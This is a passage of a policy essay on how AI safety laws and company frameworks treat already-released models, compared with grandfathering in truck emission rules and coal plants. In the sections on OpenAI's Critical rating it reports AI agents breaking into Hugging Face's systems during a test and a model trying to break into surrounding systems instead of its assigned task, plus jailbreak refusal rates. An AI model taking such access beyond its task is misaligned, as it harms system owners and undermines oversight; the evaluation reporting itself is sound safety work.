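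Casar had partly answered Reason's criticism before it was published. He said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That answers a complaint about the pause, which has a compute threshold, but not the complaint about the ban on traits, which could cover a model of any size. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar also suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI. Asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the September bill, which uses the term once and does not define it.

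On the day of the announcement, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a temporary pause lasting years might be necessary, but that the proposal went too far. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a DeepMind engineer who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of current development.

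### Reporting on an old model and withdrawing one

If a state extends SB 53's duties to an old model, the model's developer has to complete paperwork and some testing, and customers can keep using the model in the meantime. A developer that misses a deadline can fix this by publishing late and perhaps paying a fine. If Congress banned a trait that the model already had, the developer would have to remove the trait or withdraw the model. The proposed federal ban also carries far heavier penalties, with prison terms of up to 20 years, and Reason notes that they cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

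A developer may also discover the trait only after release. Suppose a new test in 2027 shows that a model on sale since 2026 can help design a biological weapon. Under SB 53, the developer would update its risk assessment and, if it released a substantially changed version, describe the results. Under the bill, it would possess a banned system from the moment the ban applied, and keeping the model after seeing the result would be at least reckless. This would give companies a reason to test less, unless the law protected those that promptly reported a finding and gave them time to act on it.

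A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Withdrawing an open-weight model may be impossible, because nobody can recall copies already on other people's computers, and a US ban could not reach copies held abroad.

The sponsors have a reason not to exempt existing models. A trait dangerous enough to justify prison is as dangerous in a model released last year as in a new one. An exemption would also reward companies that released such models before the cut-off. But the argument depends on an accurate list. If the list includes traits that ordinary commercial models have, the lack of an exemption would force companies to withdraw products that Casar says he wants to keep.

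Congress could narrow the traits to measured levels of ability, or ban new systems first and set a later date for existing ones. Neither change is likely soon. Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the session ends in early January 2027.

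## Thresholds in AI companies' own safety frameworks

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Congress would decide which abilities are too dangerous. The leading developers already decide this for themselves in published safety frameworks, which name levels of ability and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and follow it. A company can still change its thresholds whenever it likes. Anthropic issued seven new versions of its framework between March 2025 and July 2026, which is as many times as the US government changed its computer export limits between 1993 and 2002.

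The table lists the main changes. It leaves out an Anthropic revision that dealt only with governance.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommends a level of security for each threshold |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and splits the threshold for automated AI research in two |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Keeps only two levels, "High" and "Critical", drops persuasion, and tracks AI self-improvement separately |
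| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrows the list of thieves its security must stop |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Rewrites the whole policy |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research |

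The companies disagree on which capabilities need thresholds. OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added one for manipulation.

### What the frameworks require of released models

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months covering all models the company offers to the public, whatever their age. If Anthropic lowered a threshold, its next report would have to discuss whether those models had crossed it. The policy does not require the company to withdraw a model that had crossed the lowered threshold.

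OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any "new or updated deployment" that might reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. A model already deployed can come back under review if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it, releases its weights or adds significant features. If OpenAI lowered a threshold without changing the model, the wording would not clearly require a new review, so the model would in effect be grandfathered until its next significant change.

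OpenAI also has a rule for copies, which the EU's guidelines lack. A model that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from one below the High level ordinarily needs no extra safeguards unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Before the general release of a model that has reached a misuse level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. It can update the safety case and the safeguards after release as testers find new attacks or its view of the threat changes. The framework's third version, of September 2025, extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach certain levels for automating AI research. A model's release date therefore matters less under this framework than under most of the laws.

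### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a set of protections against theft of a model's weights and misuse of the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They include automated filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and tighter control over who can access the weights. Anthropic (2026) says it published its plans for these protections in October 2024, seven months before it needed them.

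Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), it had not established that the model crossed the threshold, roughly the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help with weapons. It acted as a precaution because it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, although it had done so for every earlier model.

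The older models stayed under the previous level, ASL-2. So did Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day as Opus 4, and Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October. A model's status thus depended on its test results, not its release date. This differs from grandfathering, because an older model with the same abilities as Opus 4 would have needed the same safeguards.

The older models' exemption depended on the accuracy of the tests behind it. Users often find ways to get better performance from a model after release, and OpenAI's framework treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic's policy at the time required a new full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. If the original tests had underestimated an older model, an attacker could have used it without the new filters until a later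 assessment caught the mistake.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force that May, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a released model turned out to be above a threshold and interim measures could not protect it adequately, Anthropic would withdraw it and replace it with a less capable one until the full safeguards were ready. The 2026 version has no such rule.

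### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

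| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding or action |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concludes that it cannot rule out a Critical rating for Astra |
| 7 August | Announces this and pauses work on Astra that does not meet new security controls |
| 28 August | Restarts a large training run for future versions |
| 1 September | Rates Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra |

The formal rating came two days before release, but the precautions had begun four weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The evidence for the rating was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the host computer when the browser opened a file.

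OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" after a Critical rating until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. It had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an earlier test, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. If the halt applies only once OpenAI gives the rating, it began on 1 September and ended the same day, when OpenAI published the required safeguards. A stricter reader could argue that serious doubt should have been enough, as it was for Anthropic in 2025.

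The rating changed how people could use Astra from its first day. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities and planned to widen access for defenders later. It also added automated monitoring that can stop the model mid-task. For use inside the company, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all its work with tools, and alignment tests it had to pass before staff could use it. Internal work that did not comply with these safeguards stopped until it did.

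The rating imposed no new requirements on models that customers were already using. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, stayed at High, though it was less safe than Astra in some ways. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help and Sol refused 59%. In another test, with its usual safeguards removed, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time instead of doing its assigned task, while Astra never did.

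But Sol was also much less capable. The UK AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), reported that both Astra models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol never succeeded. The institute ran these tests with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network. It considers the result evidence for the Critical rating, which OpenAI had also given to GPT-6.2 Astra.

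For that later model, the rating probably meant less new work. OpenAI's framework lets the company reuse safeguards from one release to the next, and OpenAI expects most releases to need few new ones. Most of the work comes with the first model to cross a threshold, so a company that has already done it has less reason to object when the next model crosses.

### When a competitor releases without safeguards

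All three companies make some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then announce the change, ensure that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

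If a rival published the weights of a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon, with no filters, almost any filter OpenAI kept would be more protective. The comparison with the rival would therefore constrain OpenAI very little, and the main constraint would be the condition about overall risk. OpenAI could argue that anyone planning an attack would use the rival's model, but that is less convincing if OpenAI's own model is easier to use or gives better answers. The clause covers safeguards for a whole "capability area", so a change could apply to models already on sale as well as new ones, with no notice period.

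The promise to stay stricter than the rival limits a race to the bottom. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards to just above a rival's, a rival with the same clause could not respond by lowering its own, because they would already be weaker than OpenAI's.

Anthropic went further in its February 2026 rewrite, which separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to meet the industry standard alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

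Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed those safeguards and delay until it can. In a close race with even one competitor that lacks strong safeguards, neither commitment applies, and Anthropic has said only that it would strongly consider pausing.

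*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new Risk Reports and prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, shows how easily this could spread, since it said that the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. If every company set that condition, none would have to act first.

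### Moving the line before a model reaches it

Critics of self-regulation object that a company can raise its threshold just as a model gets close to it. The timing of three of Anthropic's changes invites suspicion that it did this.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protecting a model's weights from sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal them. Anthropic argued in its policy's change log that few employees were capable of such a theft. It also argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but Anthropic could have made it months earlier.

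The second change was to the threshold for AI research, which the 2025 policy set at models that could fully automate entry-level research work. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The threshold is now either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Both are much harder to reach than the old threshold. Anthropic kept the old threshold's requirement to explain how it limited the risk from misaligned models, but moved it to a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

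Anthropic narrowed its research threshold again on 8 July 2026. The threshold now requires progress to be twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help, and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Suppose effective compute, which combines hardware growth with better algorithms, grew at most ninefold a year in that earlier period. If it would now grow only threefold a year without AI's help but still grows ninefold with it, AI has doubled the pace, because two years of threefold growth also give ninefold. But the pace is no faster than before, so the threshold is not met until growth reaches 81-fold a year. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and that if AI only offsets a slowdown, the trend may continue unchanged.

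A week after that change, Anthropic may have been very close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's public account with a review by METR, which had access to the unredacted Risk Report. The public account put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated that the private figures implied 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

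On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, before its current models had shown the doubling. This counts against the most cynical reading, because a company trying to avoid the threshold could have waited for the data. However, Anthropic's forecasts are not public, so outsiders cannot check the basis for the decision.

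The November decision also did not change the status of any released model. Anthropic did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. A company can cross a threshold based on the pace of progress without any particular model crossing it. But the policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a model above the threshold, and Anthropic's promises about competitors also depend on it having such a model or being about to have one. It is unclear whether the announcement triggered either the review requirement or the promises.

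OpenAI did not move the cyber threshold before Astra crossed it. The definition it applied in August 2026 was almost word for word the one from April 2025. But OpenAI kept discretion over safeguards, because its framework contained no safeguard standard for the Critical level until a model needed one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published soon after the 2025 revision, argued that the document was not much of a commitment because it did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. The company's own leaders decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

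Public change logs reveal late revisions but do not prevent them. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting an oversight trust the company set up, but Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

### Limits agreed between companies

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. If every leading developer joined, an agreed limit would answer two of the objections to company frameworks, because no company could change it alone or point to a rival not bound by it.

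Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure of ability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the words that actually come next in a passage. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

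Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds, which can make it much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore keep its models' perplexity just within the limit while the models became more capable. Training compute has a similar weakness as a threshold.

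Companies would also have to decide what happens to models already above a limit on its first day. The plan addresses what happens when a model passes a limit, and a model that starts above the limit never passes it. Suppose the companies adopt a capability score, with a limit that starts at 100 and rises by one point a month. Company A already sells a model that scores 106, and Company B has just finished one that scores 105. Neither company has yet shown adequate safeguards.

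| Rule for existing models | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Keeps selling | Shows safeguards or waits five months |
| Safeguards from the first day | Withdraws the model until it shows them, or for six months | Shows safeguards or waits five months |
| Three-month grace period | Sells for three months, then shows safeguards or withdraws the model for three more | Shows safeguards or waits five months |

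Because the limit rises, any exemption would expire by itself, in this case after six months. This is an advantage over a fixed threshold, under which an exemption can last as long as the model. But for five months A would be the only company in the market for the strongest models, even though B's model was slightly weaker. The companies could avoid this by starting the limit above every existing model, but the limit would then restrain nobody at first, and each company would have a reason to train a stronger model before the starting score was fixed.

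An agreement of this kind could also look like collusion. Amodei had foreseen this in September, when he asked Washington to permit or mediate safety talks between competitors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Antitrust officials would have particular reason to question an exemption that protected the companies that negotiated it.

On the day of the OpenAI proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause covers new models, so those released earlier in November could stay on sale.

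## What truck buyers and power plants did

Evidence on how AI companies respond to a cut-off date is thin. The count of releases around August 2025 would have shown only a very strong rush, and Chinese companies had reasons to order Nvidia's chips besides fear of a ban. Two older American industries offer better evidence. Heavy trucks have had to meet a series of new emission standards, and economists have monthly sales figures from before and after each one. Coal-fired power plants show what owners do when an exemption has no end date.

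### Whether the law should protect past investment

Louis Kaplow argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that governments should generally not shield firms from changes in the law. A firm gets no compensation when customers lose interest in its product, so it has a reason to forecast demand before investing. Kaplow saw a change in the law as the same kind of risk. In his view, relief weakens the incentive to anticipate the change, and investors can protect themselves by buying insurance or spreading their investments.

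Suppose a company can build a plant for $100 million. The plant will earn $130 million over its life if the law stays the same and $60 million if legislators tighten it, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Its expected earnings are $95 million, so the company should not build it. If the company expects an exemption from any new rule, it can count on $130 million and will build. But if the tighter rule is justified, the plant's pollution costs other people at least the $70 million that the exemption saves the company.

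Steven Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, looked at firms that have already invested. Suppose an ordinary filter costs $40,000, a better one costs $50,000, and the better one prevents an extra $20,000 of harm. A new plant should buy the better filter because it costs only $10,000 more. A plant that already has the ordinary filter would have to spend the full $50,000 to prevent the same harm. Society is better off if that plant keeps its filter until it wears out.

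Kaplow's argument applies to decisions that firms have yet to make, and Shavell's to money they cannot get back. A single transition rule affects both. An exemption that avoids wasteful refits also gives firms a reason to buy equipment built to the old standard just before the cut-off date, as truck buyers did, and to keep it longer afterwards, as power companies did.

### Four years' notice for truck makers

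The Clean Air Act guarantees makers of heavy vehicles both notice and stability when emission standards change. Under its section *Emission standards for new motor vehicles or new motor vehicle engines*, a new standard can start no earlier than the model year that begins four years after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopts it, and it must apply for at least three model years. Manufacturers therefore have time to design an engine and at least three years of sales over which to recover the cost.

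The standards cover new vehicles only, so a truck built under the old standard can stay on the road until its owner scraps it. The exemption applies to each truck, not to the design, so a haulage company that wants 100 trucks with the old engine has to buy all 100 before the manufacturer switches.

### Buying ahead in 2002 and 2007

In 1998 the US government settled with engine makers that it accused of cheating on emission tests. The settlements required most of the industry to meet the 2004 standards by October 2002. Lam and Bausell (2007) studied heavy-truck production in the United States and Canada from 1992 to 2003. After accounting for the economy, fuel prices, truck prices and the seasons, they found that production in the six months before the deadline was 20 to 23% higher than their model would otherwise have predicted. They wrote that the increase "might be due to" buyers choosing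 cheaper engines that did not meet the new standard. They did not measure what happened after the deadline.

The 2007 standards, which the EPA adopted in 2001, were a bigger change. They cut the limit on soot by 90% and the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, by more than 90%. The EPA expected them to raise the price of a truck by $3,230 at first, but industry analysts and manufacturers predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. Buyers also worried that the unfamiliar technology would be unreliable.

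*Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) explains why companies rush to buy trucks before an announced price increase. In the model, a company buys a truck when its expected lifetime profit, discounted to the present, at least equals its price. When new trucks become more expensive, companies stop buying until freight rates rise enough to cover the extra cost. For each extra dollar on the price, yearly revenue per truck must rise by r/(1 − e^(−rT)), where r is the discount rate and T is the truck's life in years. At a 7% discount rate and a ten-year life, this is about 14 cents, so a $10,000 price increase raises yearly revenue by about $1,390 per truck. A company that buys just before the change pays the old price and later earns the higher revenue. Companies keep buying early until the extra trucks push freight rates down enough to remove the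 gain.

The rush has some environmental benefit. The extra trucks lower freight rates, which makes the oldest and dirtiest trucks unprofitable, so they leave the road sooner. But the newly bought trucks pollute more than trucks built to the new standard would have, and they last for years. The economists did not estimate which effect was larger.

They tested the model on monthly US sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest category, from 1991 to 2015. They predicted each month's sales from economic output, the oil price, the year and the time of year, then compared actual sales with the prediction around the date of the new standard. In the seven months before the standard, companies bought about 4,450 more trucks a month than predicted. In the seven months after, they bought about 5,230 fewer a month. Sales averaged about 14,400 a month over the whole period, so the early purchases, about 31,000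 trucks in total, equaled a little over two months of normal sales. The difference between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant, which suggests that buyers mostly changed when they bought and not how much.

The monthly figures depend on the length of the period. The rise was about 2,250 trucks a month with five months on each side and about 7,380 with six. Oil prices also rose by 66% during 2007, and the economists could not fully separate the effect of this increase from that of the standard.

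The date of the change is a more serious problem. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins place it in July 2007, but FleetOwner's *To pre-buy or not*, an article for truck buyers published before the change, places it in January. *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) reported in March 2007 that production had soared in 2006 and that dealers had stocked up on trucks with the old engines. If January is right, six of the seven "before" months came after the change, and the extra sales in those months were probably old-engine trucks from dealers' stock. The model also estimates a separate normal level of sales for each year, so a surge that lasted through most of 2006 would have counted as normal for that year. The study is good evidence that buyers preferred the old trucks, but it probably misses much of the rush to buy them before the change.

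Other estimates are larger. Smith and Lockridge cited analysts who put the early purchases at about 55,000 trucks. The dealers' association NADA cites the consultancy NERA, which counted 104,077 extra purchases in 2005 and 2006.

| Source | Extra trucks before the 2007 standard | Fewer trucks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins | About 31,000 in seven months | About 37,000 in seven months |
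| Analysts cited by Smith and Lockridge | About 55,000 | No estimate |
| NERA, cited by NADA | 104,077 in 2005 and 2006 | 149,272 in 2007 and 2008 |

NERA's second figure probably overstates the standard's effect, because a recession began in December 2007. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins criticise an earlier NERA study of the same standard for not accounting for oil prices and economic growth.

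### Studies that found no rush

The consultancy ERM (2022) compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks and found no evidence that the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 or 2014 affected jobs in truck manufacturing. Three environmental groups commissioned the study. One of them, the Union of Concerned Scientists, pointed out in *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic* that four earlier studies disagreed about the size and timing of any rush to buy trucks before new standards took effect. Kenny Vieth of ACT Research, which tracks truck orders, dismissed ERM's finding as nonsense, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says No Evidence of Truck Prebuys*.

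The ERM result is weaker evidence against a rush than it looks. Manufacturers can meet a few months of extra demand with overtime, so jobs may stay level while sales jump. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had rejected light vehicles as a comparison group because oil prices and the state of the economy affect car buyers and haulage companies differently.

The two groups agree on part of the record. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, who both worked at an environmental group, found no similarly strong effect around the 1998, 2002 and 2010 standards. Their 2002 result conflicts with that of Lam and Bausell, who used production instead of sales and a steady trend over time instead of a separate level for each year. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest that 2007 was different because the standard was the most expensive and the technology the least familiar. A new standard therefore causes a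 large rush only if buyers expect a substantial cost that they can avoid by acting early.

They also needed little time to act. The EPA had announced the 2007 standard six years ahead, but according to the studies, the extra purchases came in the last few months or, at most, the last two years before it took effect. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins recommend phasing a standard in, or giving credits to firms that comply early, so that the price does not jump on a single date.

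### Waiting for the 2027 standard

The EPA adopted the next major NOx standard in December 2022, for engines from model year 2027. On 9 July 2026, it proposed to relax the accompanying rules. According to FleetOwner's *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*, the proposal would cancel a longer emissions warranty and postpone an increase in the period for which engines must meet the standard. It would also let manufacturers pay penalties instead of fully complying. The numerical limit on NOx would stay the same. The EPA estimates savings of up to $6,000 per truck (*Proposed Rule*, 2026).

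Buyers had already begun rushing to order trucks. On 4 September, *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out* (Fisher, 2026) reported that the rush had reached its limit because manufacturers were running out of production slots for the year. Orders then fell, and *EPA 2027 Uncertainty Slows Truck Orders* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026) attributed October's weak orders to fleets that had money to spend but did not know what a 2027 truck would cost or when they could get one.

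In November orders reached 57,100, the highest monthly total that ACT Research has recorded. ACT's average for October and November was 35,400 a month, which implies only about 13,700 orders in October. *Class 8 Truck Orders Roar Back in November* (Lockridge 2026) suggests that some fleets had given up waiting for the final rule. Most of the November orders look more like replacements that buyers had put off than an attempt to beat the standard, since few 2026 slots were left.

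Some of those buyers may still get old engines. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins Adjusts 2027 Engine Rollout After EPA Proposal* (2026) reported in July that Cummins, a large engine maker, had decided to keep selling its current models while introducing the new ones. In late November manufacturers were still divided about when to launch their new engines, according to FleetOwner's *EPA 2027 updates* (2026). The EPA had not issued its final rule by 4 December, four weeks before the new year.

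The four-year rule was supposed to prevent this kind of uncertainty. The Environmental Defense Fund and seven other groups argue in *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) that the rule applies to loosening standards as well as tightening them, so the EPA could not change the relevant requirements before model year 2032. They add that the proposal is retroactive, because manufacturers could begin model year 2027 as early as 2 January 2026. The EPA says it is not changing the standards themselves. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the period for which an engine must comply is part of the standard, and the groups quote the EPA's 2023 rule as evidence that it is.

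The groups also object that the delay puts manufacturers that prepared on time at a disadvantage. Most manufacturers had told the EPA that they would have a full range of compliant engines for 2027. Kaplow would recognise the problem, because a manufacturer that spent four years preparing now has to compete with one that can sell cheaper engines or pay a penalty. Companies that finished their compliance work before the EU postponed its high-risk AI rules have a similar complaint.

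Congress allowed the penalties so that the EPA could keep a standard strict without driving the slowest manufacturer out of the market. A firm that is not ready can still sell its engines, but unlike under an exemption, it pays for each one. This gives it a reason to catch up and preserves some of its rivals' advantage. How well this works depends on the size of the penalty, and the groups argue that the EPA has set it wrongly.

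The EPA's draft analysis, *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), estimates that the proposal would add 30,626 US tons of NOx in 2030 and 39,819 in 2040. The agency's forecasts for trucks have been too optimistic before. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) compared the EPA's assumptions about the 2007 standards with what had happened by 2022 and found that the agency had underestimated emissions by 0.12 million tons.

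### Power plants that stayed old

Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1970, setting emission standards for new power plants and largely sparing existing ones. In 1977 it added New Source Review, which requires companies to get a permit before building a large new source of pollution. To get one, a company usually has to install the best available pollution controls. An existing plant needs this permit only for a "major modification", meaning a physical or operational change that significantly increases emissions.

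Shavell's argument supported exempting old power plants, because adding a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas, usually costs more at an old plant than at a new one. Legislators expected the old plants to wear out and close. But the exemption made them more valuable, because a company that closed one had to replace it with a plant that needed expensive controls. Many companies therefore kept repairing plants from the 1950s and 1960s.

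Robert Stavins (2006) reviewed the evidence in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* and concluded that stricter rules for new equipment slow the replacement of old equipment, make pollution control more expensive in the long run and can even increase pollution. In *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, Garth Heutel (2011) studied the same incentive to keep old equipment by modelling when the owners of fossil-fuel plants replace their boilers. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue (1993) studied 44 electric utilities from 1969 to 1983 and found that the rules had raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by about three years, but that the extra age had no statistically significant effect on emissions.

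Owners also had a reason to avoid upgrades. James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, examined coal plants after the government began to enforce New Source Review more strictly in the late 1990s. They found that capital spending fell at the plants that stood to lose their exemption, but they found no discernible effect on those plants' fuel efficiency or emissions. John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone (2004) studied factories in New York State and found that the rules discouraged modifications but had little effect on closures.

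The evidence is strongest for delayed replacement and avoided investment. It is weaker on whether the exemption made the air dirtier than equal treatment would have. The answer depends partly on how strict the rules for new plants would have been if they had also applied to every old one, which no study can observe.

### What counts as a modification

When an exemption lasts until a plant is modified, a lot depends on what counts as a modification. Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz (2007) examine the resulting disputes in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*. Without the EPA's exemption for "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement", owners would have needed a permit to change a worn pipe. But a company can renew most of a plant over time through work that it calls routine.

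In 1990 a federal appeals court considered a plan by the Wisconsin Electric Power Company to replace major parts at a plant whose oldest unit dated from 1935. The court agreed with the EPA that the work was not routine, but it rejected part of the agency's method for predicting emissions because the method assumed that the renovated units would run all the time. In 1999 the government sued seven electricity companies over projects they had treated as maintenance, and some of the cases lasted more than a decade.

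In 2003 the EPA issued a rule to let owners replace equipment without a permit if the work cost no more than 20% of the unit's value and met certain other conditions. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006 because Congress had written that "any physical change" that increases emissions counts as a modification. The rule would have let an owner rebuild a whole plant through a series of smaller projects. The European Commission's one-third test for modified AI models also uses a numerical cutoff, and it has a similar weakness if nobody adds up successive changes.

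Another dispute was over whether to measure a plant's pollution by the hour or by the year. Duke Energy had replaced worn boiler parts so that its coal plants could run more hours a year. Suppose a plant emits 2 tons of pollution an hour and runs 5,000 hours a year before the work and 7,000 after. Its hourly rate stays the same, but its yearly emissions rise from 10,000 tons to 14,000. Duke argued that only the hourly rate mattered. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected a lower court's ruling that the EPA had to use the hourly rate, which allowed the EPA to count yearly emissions. An AI law that ends an exemption when a model becomes "more capable" or "riskier" would raise the same question, because an update can leave a model's test scores unchanged while many more people use it for longer tasks.

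### How far AI is comparable

When a costly duty starts on a single date and applies only to what comes later, AI developers have the same incentive as truck buyers to act before that date. Where an exemption ends with a significant change, as it does for high-risk systems in the EU, they have the same incentive as power companies to avoid upgrading. The possible size and duration of their responses differ from those of truck buyers and power companies.

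Factory capacity limited how many old-engine trucks buyers could get, and in 2026 the production slots ran out in the summer. If an AI exemption covers the model, as the EU's grace period does, a developer that releases a trained model once before the cut-off can then serve millions of new customers under the old rules, because copying software costs almost nothing. The closest equivalent for trucks would be a law that let a manufacturer sell unlimited old engines because it had sold one in time. The supply of chips still limits how many customers a developer can serve, but that limit does not depend on the cut-off date.

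This also changes what researchers should measure. Economists could detect the truck rush because buyers made thousands of separate purchases earlier. A rush in AI might be three or four releases brought forward by a few weeks. Researchers could detect it more easily by measuring the time between the end of training and release, or the share of customers still using exempt models a year later.

AI also differs from trucking in who makes the decision. Haulage companies rushed to buy, while manufacturers dreaded the slump that followed and the cost of adjusting their factories. An AI developer chooses its own release date and keeps the benefit, so no supplier has an interest in preventing a rush.

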